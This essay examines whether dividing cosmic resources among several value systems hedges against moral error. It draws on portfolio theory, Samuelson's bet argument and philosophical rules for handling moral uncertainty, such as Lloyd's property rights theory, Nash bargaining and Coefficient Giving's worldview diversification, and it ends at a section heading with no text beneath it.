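# Dividing cosmic resources among many value systems as a hedge against moral error

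## The argument for spreading resources across value systems

Cosmic resources are the matter, energy and space that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. If humanity settles space, someone will choose how to use these resources, and the choice will depend on a value system. A value system is a view of what makes outcomes good or bad, together with the ends its adherents would pursue if they had the resources. Adherents of a single value system could control all the resources, or adherents of many could each control a share to use as they see fit.

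Moral philosophers disagree about which value system is correct. Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct, rather than about the facts. A person could know exactly what every possible future would contain and still not know which was best. Investors who don't know which companies will do well usually buy a little of many. The portfolio argument is that cosmic resources should likewise be divided among several value systems, so that a moral error spoils only part of the future.

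### What there is to divide, and why a division could last

The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that there are roughly 10^22 accessible star systems. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a figure of the same order of magnitude in *Better Futures* (2025), and counts 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, the region that a civilisation from Earth could still influence.

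Forethought suggests that borders in space might not keep moving as borders on Earth do, partly because star systems may favour the defender. A group could hold one against a much richer attacker, who would struggle to hit a particular target across light-years. The defender could also release clouds of dust or credibly threaten to destroy whatever the attacker came for. If so, the first settlers would keep what they took, along with the values and governments they brought. MacAskill adds that the first wave of the fastest self-replicating probes could therefore permanently control almost everything that anyone will ever reach.

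The other reason is enforcement. Forethought argues that artificial general intelligence could uphold a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check their current goals against the originals. It defines lock-in as a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and considers some lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement about technology nobody has built. Sceptics hold that the effects of everything short of extinction, including dictatorships and world wars, eventually fade. If they are right, a division of the cosmos would dissolve in time, but so would a monopoly, and the choice between them would matter much less.

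### When one value system decides everything

A single-view catastrophe is a future in which all resources are used according to one mistaken value system, and it may not look like a catastrophe to the people living in it. MacAskill lists ways a rich and peaceful civilisation could lose most of what it might have achieved. Its leaders could wrongly discount the future and use up resources early. They could fill the galaxies with near-identical happy lives when diversity mattered, or ban the most valuable goods as unnatural.

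He also offers a toy model of why one error can remove so much of the future's value. In the model, that value is the product of several independent factors, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product halves with each factor added. With five factors it is about 0.03, and even a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034.

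One can speak of the "right" value system without assuming that moral facts exist. MacAskill observes that where a realist refers to the correct moral view, an anti-realist can think instead of the preferences she would have after some ideal process of reflection. Both can worry that the future will go wrong by their own standards.

A single ruler, even with enough time and good advice, might not work out the right view and act on it. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) addresses the hope that he would, which a surprising number of readers of its drafts shared. The ruler might learn the truth and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that would change his mind. If moral facts exist, the correct view would probably strike most people as weird, even alien. If they do not, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same view. Even two classical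 utilitarians, who both aim at the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on what kind of brain or computer produces happiness most efficiently and on which experiences are best. Forethought also notes that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the right view, which is a reason to spread power, and resources with it.

### The portfolio argument and its price

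Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Nobody knows for certain which value system is right.
2. If one value system decides everything and it is mistaken, the future loses most of the value it could have had, and lock-in may make the loss permanent.
3. If several value systems each decide a share, the right one is more likely to be among them, and the future keeps at least part of its value.
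4. A smaller but surer gain is better than a larger, riskier one.
5. So cosmic resources should go to several value systems.

Most of the difficulty lies in the preference for a smaller, surer gain. Harry Markowitz's "Portfolio Selection" (1952), which set out a mathematical treatment of diversification, begins with an investor who lacks this preference and cares only about expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. A portfolio's expected return is a weighted average of the expected returns of its holdings, so it can't exceed the highest of them. This investor should therefore put all his money into the security with the highest expected return. If several securities tie for the highest, any mixture of them does equally well, but no better.

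Markowitz thought diversification was obviously sensible, so he rejected the rule of maximizing expected return alone. Under his replacement, the investor wants both high expected return and low variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value. Such an investor should consider only efficient portfolios, which have the least variance for their level of expected return and the most expected return for their level of variance. Almost all efficient portfolios are mixtures of assets.

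An invented example applies this to value systems. Exactly one of two views, A and B, is right. An observer has 60% credence in A, meaning she thinks it is 60% likely to be right, and 40% credence in B. The future's score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible use of all cosmic resources according to whichever view is right. Putting two moral views on one scale is questionable; MacAskill does it in an example of his own and calls the choice arbitrary. The example assumes for now that resources are worth nothing in the hands of the wrong view's adherents, and that value is linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good.

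If A's adherents receive everything, the expected value is 0.60. If shares match credences, it is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The hedge lowers the expected value by 0.08, as Markowitz's first rule implies, but it also narrows the spread of outcomes. The table gives the spread as a standard deviation (the square root of the variance), and its last column covers the case where value is the square root of the share.

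| Shares of A and B | Linear value: mean | Linear value: standard deviation | Square-root value: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.600 |
| 69 / 31 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.721 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.718 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.707 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.400 |

With linear value, each percentage point of resources moved from A to B lowers expected value by 0.002. Up to a 50/50 split, it also lowers the spread, so every division from 100/0 to 50/50 is efficient in Markowitz's sense. Giving B more than half lowers expected value and increases the spread, so the observer has no reason to do it. A 50/50 split yields 0.5 whichever view is right and whatever her credences, which is useful if she distrusts them. If the reasonable credence in A were 30%, giving everything to A would have an expected value of only 0.30.

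The assumption that adherents of the wrong view produce nothing of value is harsh. If their share yields some fraction r of the best possible value, the expected loss from the 60/40 split falls to 0.08 × (1 − r), which is 0.04 when r is a half. The size of r depends on how much better the best use of resources is than ordinary uses. Forethought is agnostic about the claim that the best use is more than a thousand times better than almost all other likely uses, which would put r close to zero. If the share does harm, r is negative and the loss rises above 0.08.

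### Diminishing returns and aversion to risk

In the last column of the table, value is the square root of the share of resources, so each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. A quarter of the cosmos gives half the value. Giving everything to A still yields 0.60, since the square roots of 1 and 0 are 1 and 0. The 60/40 split now yields 0.6 × √0.6 + 0.4 × √0.4, or about 0.72, so the hedge raises the expected value, where before it lowered it. The best division makes the shares proportional to the squares of the credences, which comes to 69/31, but it improves on 60/40 by less than 0.01.

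If value grows with the logarithm of the share, the best shares equal the credences. With s as A's share, the observer maximises 0.6 log s + 0.4 log (1 − s), and the maximum lies where 0.6/s = 0.4/(1 − s), which gives s = 0.6. The arithmetic recommends matching shares to credences only for this shape of value, even though matching looks fair. The shape is also peculiar because it makes a share of zero infinitely bad. An observer who assigns some view a one-in-a-million chance of being right must therefore give its adherents a millionth of the cosmos, or about 10^16 star systems.

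Hedging can also be worthwhile when value is linear, if the evaluator is risk-averse, meaning that she prefers a sure outcome to a gamble with the same expected value. Suppose she scores each division by its mean minus its variance. Giving everything to A then scores 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, while a 60/40 split scores about 0.51, close to the highest possible score. If she is only mildly risk-averse and subtracts a fifth of the variance, she should still give everything to A.

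Diminishing returns and risk aversion are hard to separate. MacAskill defines the value of a future as the probability p at which a person finds that future exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. So anyone who prefers half the cosmos for certain to a coin toss for all or nothing values the half at more than 0.5, and therefore has diminishing returns. The two differ only for someone who measures value in some other way and also dislikes spread in the result. In finance, Markowitz defended mean and variance in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) as an approximation to expected utility, in which the curvature of the investor's utility represents the dislike of risk. He also warned that diversification achieves little when holdings tend to move together, even if there are many of them. Moral errors that several societies share would limit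 diversification in the same way.

Dividing resources among value systems is a useful hedge only if value has diminishing returns or the evaluator is risk-averse, and both conditions are less secure than they first appear. Many people feel that a flourishing solar system would already be most of the way to an ideal future, which implies diminishing returns, but MacAskill points out that such a view may be close to linear in practice. The universe probably extends far beyond what anyone can observe and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. If the diminishing returns apply to the value of the universe as a whole, then anything humanity does adds a tiny amount to a huge total, and over so small a range value rises almost linearly with resources.

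With the square root, this happens quickly. Suppose the rest of the universe already contains the equivalent of 10,000 regions like ours, each at its best. Half of our region then adds 50.0006% of the value that the whole region could add, compared with 71% if ours were the only region, so almost all the benefit of the hedge is gone.

A view can keep the diminishing returns only if it applies them to the difference that humanity makes and sets a fairly low ceiling on that difference. MacAskill finds such views implausible. Among other faults, they can rank one gamble above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

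### Adding risks and dividing them

People sometimes feel safe for a different reason, believing the cosmos is so large that good and bad luck must average out. The economist Paul Samuelson refuted the same reasoning in his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*. He had offered some colleagues at lunch a bet on one coin toss, in which they would either win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he was willing to take a hundred such bets, since the law of averages would make him virtually sure to come out ahead.

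He was right about the odds, since he profits from a hundred tosses if he calls 34 or more correctly, which has a probability above 99%. But his worst case has grown from losing $100 to losing $10,000, and a person who minds the first loss should mind the second much more. Samuelson proved that if someone would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he could reach during the sequence, he cannot consistently accept the sequence.

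The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of a hundredth the size, $2 against $1. One large bet has an expected gain of $50 and a standard deviation of $150. A hundred large bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,500. A hundred small bets also have an expected gain of $50, but a standard deviation of only $15. In Samuelson's account, insurers likewise reduce risk by dividing it among more owners, and insuring more ships is not enough on its own.

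Economists have since argued about how widely the theorem applies. Samuelson conceded in a footnote that a long sequence could be worth taking for someone who would accept the single bet at higher incomes. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and argued that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite usual. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, sides with Samuelson for people who grow less averse to a given risk as they get richer, a standard assumption in economics. For one such person, the wealth needed to make Samuelson's bet acceptable rises from 401 for a single toss to 1,103 for eleven. This dispute is about adding bets and does not affect the advice to divide them.

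Settling 10^22 star systems under view A gives only one chance of getting things right, because A is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere. Settling more galaxies under A raises the stake but leaves the probability of total failure at 40%. Repeating a favorable bet can push the probability of loss below 1%, but only when the outcomes are independent. Here, only dividing a fixed total of resources between A and B lowers the probability of total failure.

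Unlike Samuelson's colleague, though, the moral hedger gives something up by spreading the bet. Each of the hundred small bets is as favourable per dollar as the large one, so splitting the bet does not reduce the expected gain. A share for B is a worse bet than a share for A, which is why the observer loses 0.08 when value is linear.

### Many rival views

Spreading resources does not lower expected value when the observer considers all the views equally likely. Suppose there are n views, exactly one of which is right, and value is linear in resources. If she gives each view's adherents an equal share, the right view's adherents control 1/n of the resources, and the future is certain to achieve 1/n of its possible value. If she picks one view at random and gives its adherents everything, she has a 1/n chance of achieving all the value and otherwise achieves none. The mean is 1/n either way,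 but the variance is zero for equal shares and (1/n)(1 − 1/n) for the random pick. With ten views, equal shares guarantee 0.1 of the possible value, while the random pick has the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Markowitz noticed this tie, in which every mixture does equally well, so a linear evaluator with no aversion to risk has no reason to prefer equal shares to a random pick. Samuelson also described the certainty that comes from covering every outcome. A lottery owner who has sold every ticket bears no risk, whereas a run of bad luck can still bankrupt a casino that has the odds in its favour. Similarly, giving every candidate view an equal share removes the risk that the right view gets nothing, but only if that view is among the candidates.

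With diminishing returns, dividing resources equally among value systems is much better than giving everything to one system picked at random. If exactly one system is correct and value is the square root of the share it receives, equal shares among ten systems guarantee a value of about 0.32, while the random pick has an expected value of 0.1. With a hundred systems, the values are 0.1 and 0.01.

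If value is linear in resources, the certainty that the correct value system gets a share may not be worth much. Dividing resources equally among a hundred value systems secures only 1% of the possible value, though that is still about 10^20 star systems used as well as they could be, which is more good than anyone has ever achieved. MacAskill calls a future mostly great if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. By that definition, equal division among three or more rival linear views rules out a mostly great future as well as a worthless one. Whether equal division is a mistake depends on what would happen otherwise. According to Forethought, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10% of what it might be, so a guaranteed tenth would match the top of his range.

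This variance comes from an observer's uncertainty about which view is right, and it measures how far the outcome could lie from her expectation. Dividing resources among value systems doesn't make the physical universe less random, and if A is right, it was right all along. A convinced adherent of A therefore sees no variance to reduce. To him, the 60/40 split is a certain loss of 40% of the cosmos. He would be irrational to welcome it as a hedge, though he might accept it for the sake of peace or as part of a trade.

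The comparison with finance is also weakest here. An investor can see how her holdings perform and adjust them, but the observer may never learn which moral view was right, and lock-in could prevent any adjustment even if she did. Markowitz held that his method is practical only if the investor wants to trade return against variance and can form reasonable beliefs about how the securities will perform. Records of past returns can help her form those beliefs. Moral views have no such record, and a credence of 60% in one of them is a judgement that another careful person may not share.

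### Futures of intermediate value

Division also has a consequence that does not depend on anyone's attitude to risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok for people who want to do the most good impartially. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which means premature human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The rule makes most sense if likely futures fall into two clusters, one very good and the other close to worthless, with little in between. Forethought calls this picture Dichotomy and argues against it.

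Some people defend Dichotomy by arguing that the best use of resources is so much better than any other that only a civilisation devoted to it achieves significant value. Others expect every society above some threshold of decency to drift towards the ideal in the long run, so that survivors end up either near the top or near the bottom. Forethought replies to both that resources may be divided. Even if the best use is a thousand times better than the rest, some groups may pursue it while others do not, and the future could then achieve anything from roughly 0 to 100% of its possible value, depending on how much of the cosmos the groups pursuing it control. If some societies drift towards the ideal and others never do, the total again falls in between. The same holds when a single group or person splits a budget between selfish and moral ends.

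In the example with linear value, a cosmos under one view is worth either 1 or 0, which is exactly Dichotomy. If two views split the resources 60/40, it is worth 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which view is right. Forethought's point is about which futures are possible, not whether divided ones are better on average.

Dividing resources among value systems changes what people can usefully work on. If shares can vary, people can try to influence the right view's share. Forethought argues that slightly better representation for better moral views at the time of settlement could slightly raise the expected value of the whole long-term future. Slight changes can be worth a lot. Suppose that humanity has a 90% chance of survival, that the right view is on course for 10% of the resources, and that value on this view is linear in resources. Raising its share to 11% then adds as much expected value as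 raising the chance of survival to 99%.

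## A donor who splits a fund between two moral views

Some donors who are unsure what matters most already hedge by giving part of a fund to the cause that one moral view favours and the rest to the cause that another favours. Even a very large fund is negligible next to 10^22 star systems, but philosophers have studied the donor's choice closely, and they disagree about whether she should split the money.

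### Two donors

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a case called Torn Up, in which a donor named Jane intends to give away her fortune but cannot decide between two moral theories. The theories represent value systems here. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and the other that she should support local soup kitchens. She is also certain that it is wrong to make a sacrifice for anything less than the best cause, so it does not help her that both causes are good.

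Harry Lloyd's working paper *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives exact credences in a similar case, called Distribution. An investment banker plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that ranks global health charities far above everything else, and 40% credence in a theory whose top-ranked charities benefit future generations by fighting climate change. Each theory ranks the other's top-ranked charities second. She knows exactly what every gift would achieve, so all her uncertainty is moral.

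Many people would tell Jane to give 60% to health and 40% to future generations. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this Proportionality, the view that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. They think it is attractive in Torn Up because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, and because both theories treat the gift as one of the most important choices she will ever make.

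The intuition in favor of splitting could be a bias. Lloyd mentions that investors often divide their savings evenly among whatever funds they are offered. Those offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund put only one-fifth into bonds. He replies that his intuition about Distribution survives reflection much better than any he has about proportional investing. That is weak evidence, so the case for splitting needs a rule that explains why a split is right.

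### A funder that divides billions

Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, adopted a hedge of this kind. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained it in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs may concern morality, facts or how to reason under uncertainty, so the policy hedges against more than moral error.

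Karnofsky began with the case against diversifying. By his estimates, the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns to free hens from cages gained the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years are equally valuable, and none if chickens' suffering does not matter. Even a 1% credence in equal value makes the campaigns 100 times better in expectation. Karnofsky added that a philanthropist has less reason than an investor to fear failure, because doing no good is not like going bankrupt. Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk-neutral, so it could not use risk aversion to justify its hedge.

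Karnofsky's argument for splitting the budget relied largely on diminishing returns. He guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare, once a funder gives tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does one unit of good under each of nine and five units under the best. Spreading the budget then yields 14 units, while giving it all to the best yields 10. Concentrating would do more good if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky also noted that some causes, such as cash transfers to the global poor, show little sign of diminishing returns.

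Karnofsky offered a further argument for people whose values can't be measured on a common scale. If they had to decide together how to use resources before knowing how much each would have, they might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others should support everyone's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose only about half of what she could have achieved by her own standards, while each of the others would gain far more. Karnofsky also valued being able to change course, since a funder with staff in many fields can move money quickly if another worldview comes to look best.

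Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion, and that it was turning its programme areas into funds that other donors could support. It still divides its giving among several worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as humans. The funder generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview. This resembles Proportionality, though the funder claims no precise formula.

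Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for splitting its funds have shifted in emphasis. It now finds the most compelling argument to be that worldviews often have no shared scale, and it accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard. Its second reason is diminishing returns, which would apply even if there were a shared scale. It also thinks smaller donors can sensibly focus on a single area, which is roughly the opposite of what Jane should do under Proportionality.

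### What each rule recommends

The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, under which the donor follows whichever theory she finds most credible. In the Distribution case, this means the banker should give everything to health. The rule can go badly wrong when credence is spread across many theories. Lloyd imagines 98 theories with 1% credence each, all of which rank option A best and option B worst, and one theory with 2% credence that reverses the order. Under My Favourite Theory, the donor should choose B, even though theories holding 98% of her credence rank it worst.

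The most popular rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the moral reasons for doing it. For each action, the donor multiplies the choiceworthiness under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. She then picks the action with the highest total. The rule treats moral uncertainty the way expected utility theory treats uncertainty about facts.

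To apply it to Distribution, Lloyd assumes that a dollar does five times as much good in health as in climate work according to the health theory, and the reverse according to the future theory. If h% of the money goes to health, the health theory's score is 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h, and the future theory's is h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h. The expected score is 0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h, which is highest when h is 100. Giving everything to health scores 340 and the 60/40 split scores 308, so the split has an expected score about 9% lower.

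The rule can support a split if returns diminish. If the good done in each cause grows with the square root of the money, the best share for health is about 63%. If it grows with the logarithm, the share is about 57%. Both are close to 60%, but only because of the numbers chosen. Lloyd says the rule supports Proportionality only by coincidence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explore a different rule, based on John Nash's bargaining theory. The donor imagines a representative for each theory and asks what deal they would reach. This requires a disagreement point, the outcome if they fail to agree. One candidate is the "anti-utopia" point, at which each theory gets the worst result available by its own standards. Another is the "random dictator" point, a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding everything equals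 the donor's credence in her theory. The rule selects the option with the greatest product of the theories' gains over the disagreement point, with each gain raised to the power of the donor's credence in that theory.

In Distribution, the worst score for either theory is 100. The gains are therefore 4h for health and 4(100 − h) for future generations, and the donor maximises (4h)^0.6 × (4(100 − h))^0.4. The maximum is at h = 60, so the rule gives the proportional split even though value is linear. This happens because maximising the product is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of the gains, which also matched shares to credences in the portfolio example. The rule thus builds in an aversion to moral risk that neither theory need include.

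Because both theories are linear, each is indifferent between a certain 60/40 split and a lottery with a 60% chance that health gets everything. The Nash rule is therefore indifferent too, and a donor could follow it by tossing a weighted coin for the whole fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see this as a defect, and doubt that people who like splitting would be just as happy with the coin. In the 2019 draft they tentatively judged the Nash approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the published version's softer verdict that neither approach is clearly better.

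The proportional result can also fail when one theory is risk-averse. Suppose the health theory's value grows with the square root of the health charities' share, while the future theory's value stays linear. The health representative would then accept 36% of the fund for certain in place of a 60% chance of all of it, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. Lloyd shows that health gets only half the fund with a random dictator as the disagreement point, and about 43% with the anti-utopia point. He sees no reason why a theory should lose influence because it is cautious.

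Under his own proposal, the property rights theory, the donor imagines that each moral theory's representative owns a share of the money equal to the donor's credence in that theory, and may spend it or trade with the others. In Distribution, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so on this theory the banker should give 60% to health and 40% to future generations, whatever the moral theories' attitudes to risk. Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a similar view, the Moral Marketplace Theory, which uses Nash's formula to choose among mutually beneficial trades.

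| Rule | Share for health in Distribution | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 100% | Only the most credible theory counts |
| Expected choiceworthiness, linear value | 100% | The theories' scores share a scale |
| Expected choiceworthiness, square-root value | 63% | The same, with returns diminishing equally in both causes |
| Nash bargaining, linear value | 60%, or a lottery with the same average | The theories rank gambles by expected value |
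| Nash bargaining, cautious health theory | 43% to 50% | The result depends on the disagreement point |
| Property rights | 60% | Credence entitles a theory to resources |

The property rights theory supports Proportionality most firmly, but partly because Lloyd assumes that credence gives a moral theory a claim to a share. Someone who thinks credence should only weight the stakes, as in an ordinary bet, has no reason to accept that assumption.

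### The cost of splitting

A consequentialist who values each dollar's good equally, and who can compare the two theories' scores, should object to the 60/40 split because it loses 32 units of expected good without any compensating gain. Diminishing returns do not justify Jane's split. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that one donor's wealth is small next to worldwide spending on such causes, so doubling her gift roughly doubles its effect. Coefficient Giving can appeal to diminishing returns because, unlike most donors, it is large enough to use up the best opportunities in a field.

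Jane can therefore justify her split only by rejecting the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, under which the split is wrong. Advocates of the rule argue that it is simply expected utility applied to morality. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, finds it inelegant to treat moral and factual uncertainty differently unless something forces us to.

Lloyd thinks several things do. Over a long run of independent bets, such as rolls of a die, maximising expected value almost certainly does best. Moral bets are not independent, as the example of settling more galaxies under view A shows. This is a difference, but many people also maximise expected value in factual gambles they will face only once. The argument therefore removes one justification for maximising expected value but leaves others.

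He also argues that the analogy leads to a regress. Some moral theories recommend avoiding risk and others recommend risk neutrality. If a donor is unsure which is right and treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty, she must also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. She is then unsure how to handle that second uncertainty, and so on. Lloyd avoids the regress by allowing her to be certain of a rule such as property rights, but it is hard to see why someone with so many doubts about morality would have none about that rule.

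Kaczmarek and colleagues offer the simpler defence that the donor should look for a good compromise between theories rather than the best gamble. On this view, the donor gives up the 32 units for the sake of the compromise. People who want their giving to do as much good as possible will think this loss too large, but those who feel answerable to each of their moral convictions may not.

### When fixed shares waste money

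Strict proportionality also fails by its own standard when the causes oppose each other. In a case called Procreation, Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that Jane is equally divided between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which condemns creating anyone. She could fund a fertility initiative that leads to two more births or a contraception initiative that prevents two. If she splits her money between them, the effects cancel out, whereas both theories agree that bed nets against malaria would do some good.

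In the paper's example, spending the whole fund on a theory's favoured initiative is worth 10 to that theory, spending it on the opposed initiative is worth −10, and spending it on bed nets is worth 3. The 50/50 split is then worth 0 to both theories, while bed nets are worth 3 to both. The two representatives would therefore agree to put everything into bed nets, which is what the Moral Marketplace Theory recommends. The split happens only if they make no deal.

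A donor can also waste money by splitting it evenly in each period. In Lloyd's case Priorities, a donor with equal credence in two theories has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. One theory gives by far the most weight to something she can buy only now, and the other to something she can buy only later. If each theory's representative spends half of the money in each period, each gets 750 units of value. If the first theory's representative controls all the spending now and the second's controls all of it later, each gets 1,100.

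A funder with a fixed budget for each worldview misses such gains. The blog post *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* (2023) considers two remedies. The funder could let the worldviews' representatives negotiate, or it could estimate the relative value of projects in different fields and move money until an extra dollar does equal good in every field and every year. The second remedy amounts to maximising expected value, so a funder who thinks the worldviews share no common scale of value cannot use it.

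Negotiation has its own problem, because the result depends on how many choices the donor considers together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who is equally divided between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours work on extinction, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people. If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. If she treats them as one, the solution is to let the two die and fund work on extinction, which follows each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger.

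Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry that any choice of frame is arbitrary unless the donor plans her whole life at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should consider together all the choices she can make now. Jenny can make both choices now, so on their view she should consider them together. This is reasonable for two choices, but it leaves unclear how far ahead a funder with hundreds of grants and many years of work should plan.

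### Whether moral theories share a scale

Much of this dispute depends on whether it makes sense to say that one theory has more at stake than another. Lloyd's calculation assumed that the banker's two theories measure good in the same units. If the climate theory's units were ten times as large, the expected score would be 0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(5,000 − 40h) = 2,060 − 13.6h, and she should give everything to the future despite having only 40% credence in the climate theory.

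When moral views are scored in comparable units, an improbable view can determine the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about 10^19 are alive at any time. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she may have to devote her life to a project she considers almost certainly pointless. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and they disagree about whether it is a mistake. Nash bargaining is less prone to it. Multiplying every score in one theory by ten multiplies that theory's gains by ten for every option, so the same option wins. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that with some disagreement points, a theory with very little credence can still prevail.

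William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have argued that at least some moral theories are comparable. Lloyd discusses their example of two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts the happiness of animals and one that counts only that of humans. Both seem to give the same value to saving a human life, which would provide a common unit. Lloyd disagrees because the version that counts animals sometimes permits harming a human for the animals' sake, so one could just as well say that it gives humans less weight. He sees no principled way to choose between the two descriptions.

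He also gives a case where an obvious common unit leads to an absurd result. Total utilitarianism aims at the greatest sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism at the highest average. Suppose one unit of total happiness counts for as much on the first theory as one unit of average happiness does on the second. If the population then rose from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halved, the stakes would be 12 billion times higher on the total view than on the average view, so the total view would prevail even for someone almost certain of the average view.

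One response is to rescale each theory's scores so that the gap between the best and the worst option is the same for every theory. In Distribution the gap is already 400 for both theories, so the banker still gives everything to health. Rescaling can also let an option nobody would choose change the decision. In another case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker, Abdullah, is unsure whether utilitarianism should count all species or only humans. He considers cash transfers, vegan leaflets and eradicating a disease that mostly harms humans but also affects some animals. If he gives both views equal credence and rescales their scores, he should choose eradication. Then someone applies for money to inject rats with random chemicals. Nobody would fund this, but it widens the gap for the all-species view, so that view's other scores count for less after rescaling, and Abdullah should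 switch to cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest calculating the gap only from options that no other option beats on every theory, which removes the anomaly.

Expected choiceworthiness can't be calculated if moral theories are not comparable, which makes a rule based on ownership or bargaining much more attractive. But if theories are comparable, such a rule ignores important differences in how much is at stake under each one. Lloyd admits that his theory treats a donor's credence in a view the same as credence in a version of it with a hundred times as much at stake. Some donors are unwilling to let philosophical arguments settle the matter. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes Alexander Berger, now the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, saying he trusts philosophy "a little bit less".

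### From a gift to the cosmos

Jane's gift adds to what many other people spend. If she backs the wrong cause, others still fund the right one, and they can move their money if one cause has too much. She therefore needs to know only what one more dollar does. A division of cosmic resources sets the total each value system receives, and a system without a share may never receive anything. The consequences of the division therefore depend on how value changes over the whole range from none of the cosmos to all of it.

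Diminishing returns could matter more at cosmic scale, as in the square-root example, but Karnofsky's reason for expecting them does not apply there. A funder runs short of excellent projects because a field has only so many at a given time, whereas a civilisation that settles a galaxy creates its own. The ability to change course, another of his reasons for splitting a fund, disappears if the division is permanent.

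Shares of cosmic resources would also belong to people, who would have obtained them through wealth, votes, force or agreement and could keep them even after everyone else had concluded that their values were wrong. In Lloyd's model, by contrast, a representative owns a share because the donor has some credence in her theory. If the donor loses confidence in it, the representative's share shrinks, even if earlier deals promised her more, because Lloyd thinks the "dead hand" of past credences should not govern anyone.

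Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, and that no fact determines what would happen if the theories failed to agree. If powerholders, the people or groups with a say over how cosmic resources are used, failed to agree, there would be real consequences. They might fight, or each might keep what it already had, and whoever had the least to lose from a breakdown would have the stronger bargaining position.

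Real negotiators can still find the kind of gain that Jane finds in bed nets. Ord calls this moral trade, an exchange that each party thinks improves the world by its own moral view. People who care most about different things, such as nearby and distant galaxies, might all do better by trading than under a proportional split. But unlike Jane's imagined representatives, they might also lie about what they value, break their agreements or make threats.

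## The Milky Way for one view and the distant galaxies for another

Dividing cosmic resources is easiest when one group wants a small part of them and another wants as much as it can get. Forethought imagines a society in which most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. A common-sense utopia would nearly satisfy the majority. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes one in which about a hundred billion people at any time live happily and freely, on Earth or beyond it, with no war and very little animal suffering. If the majority settles the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, the utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and each group gets a future almost as good as possible by its own standards.

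### Shells around the Earth

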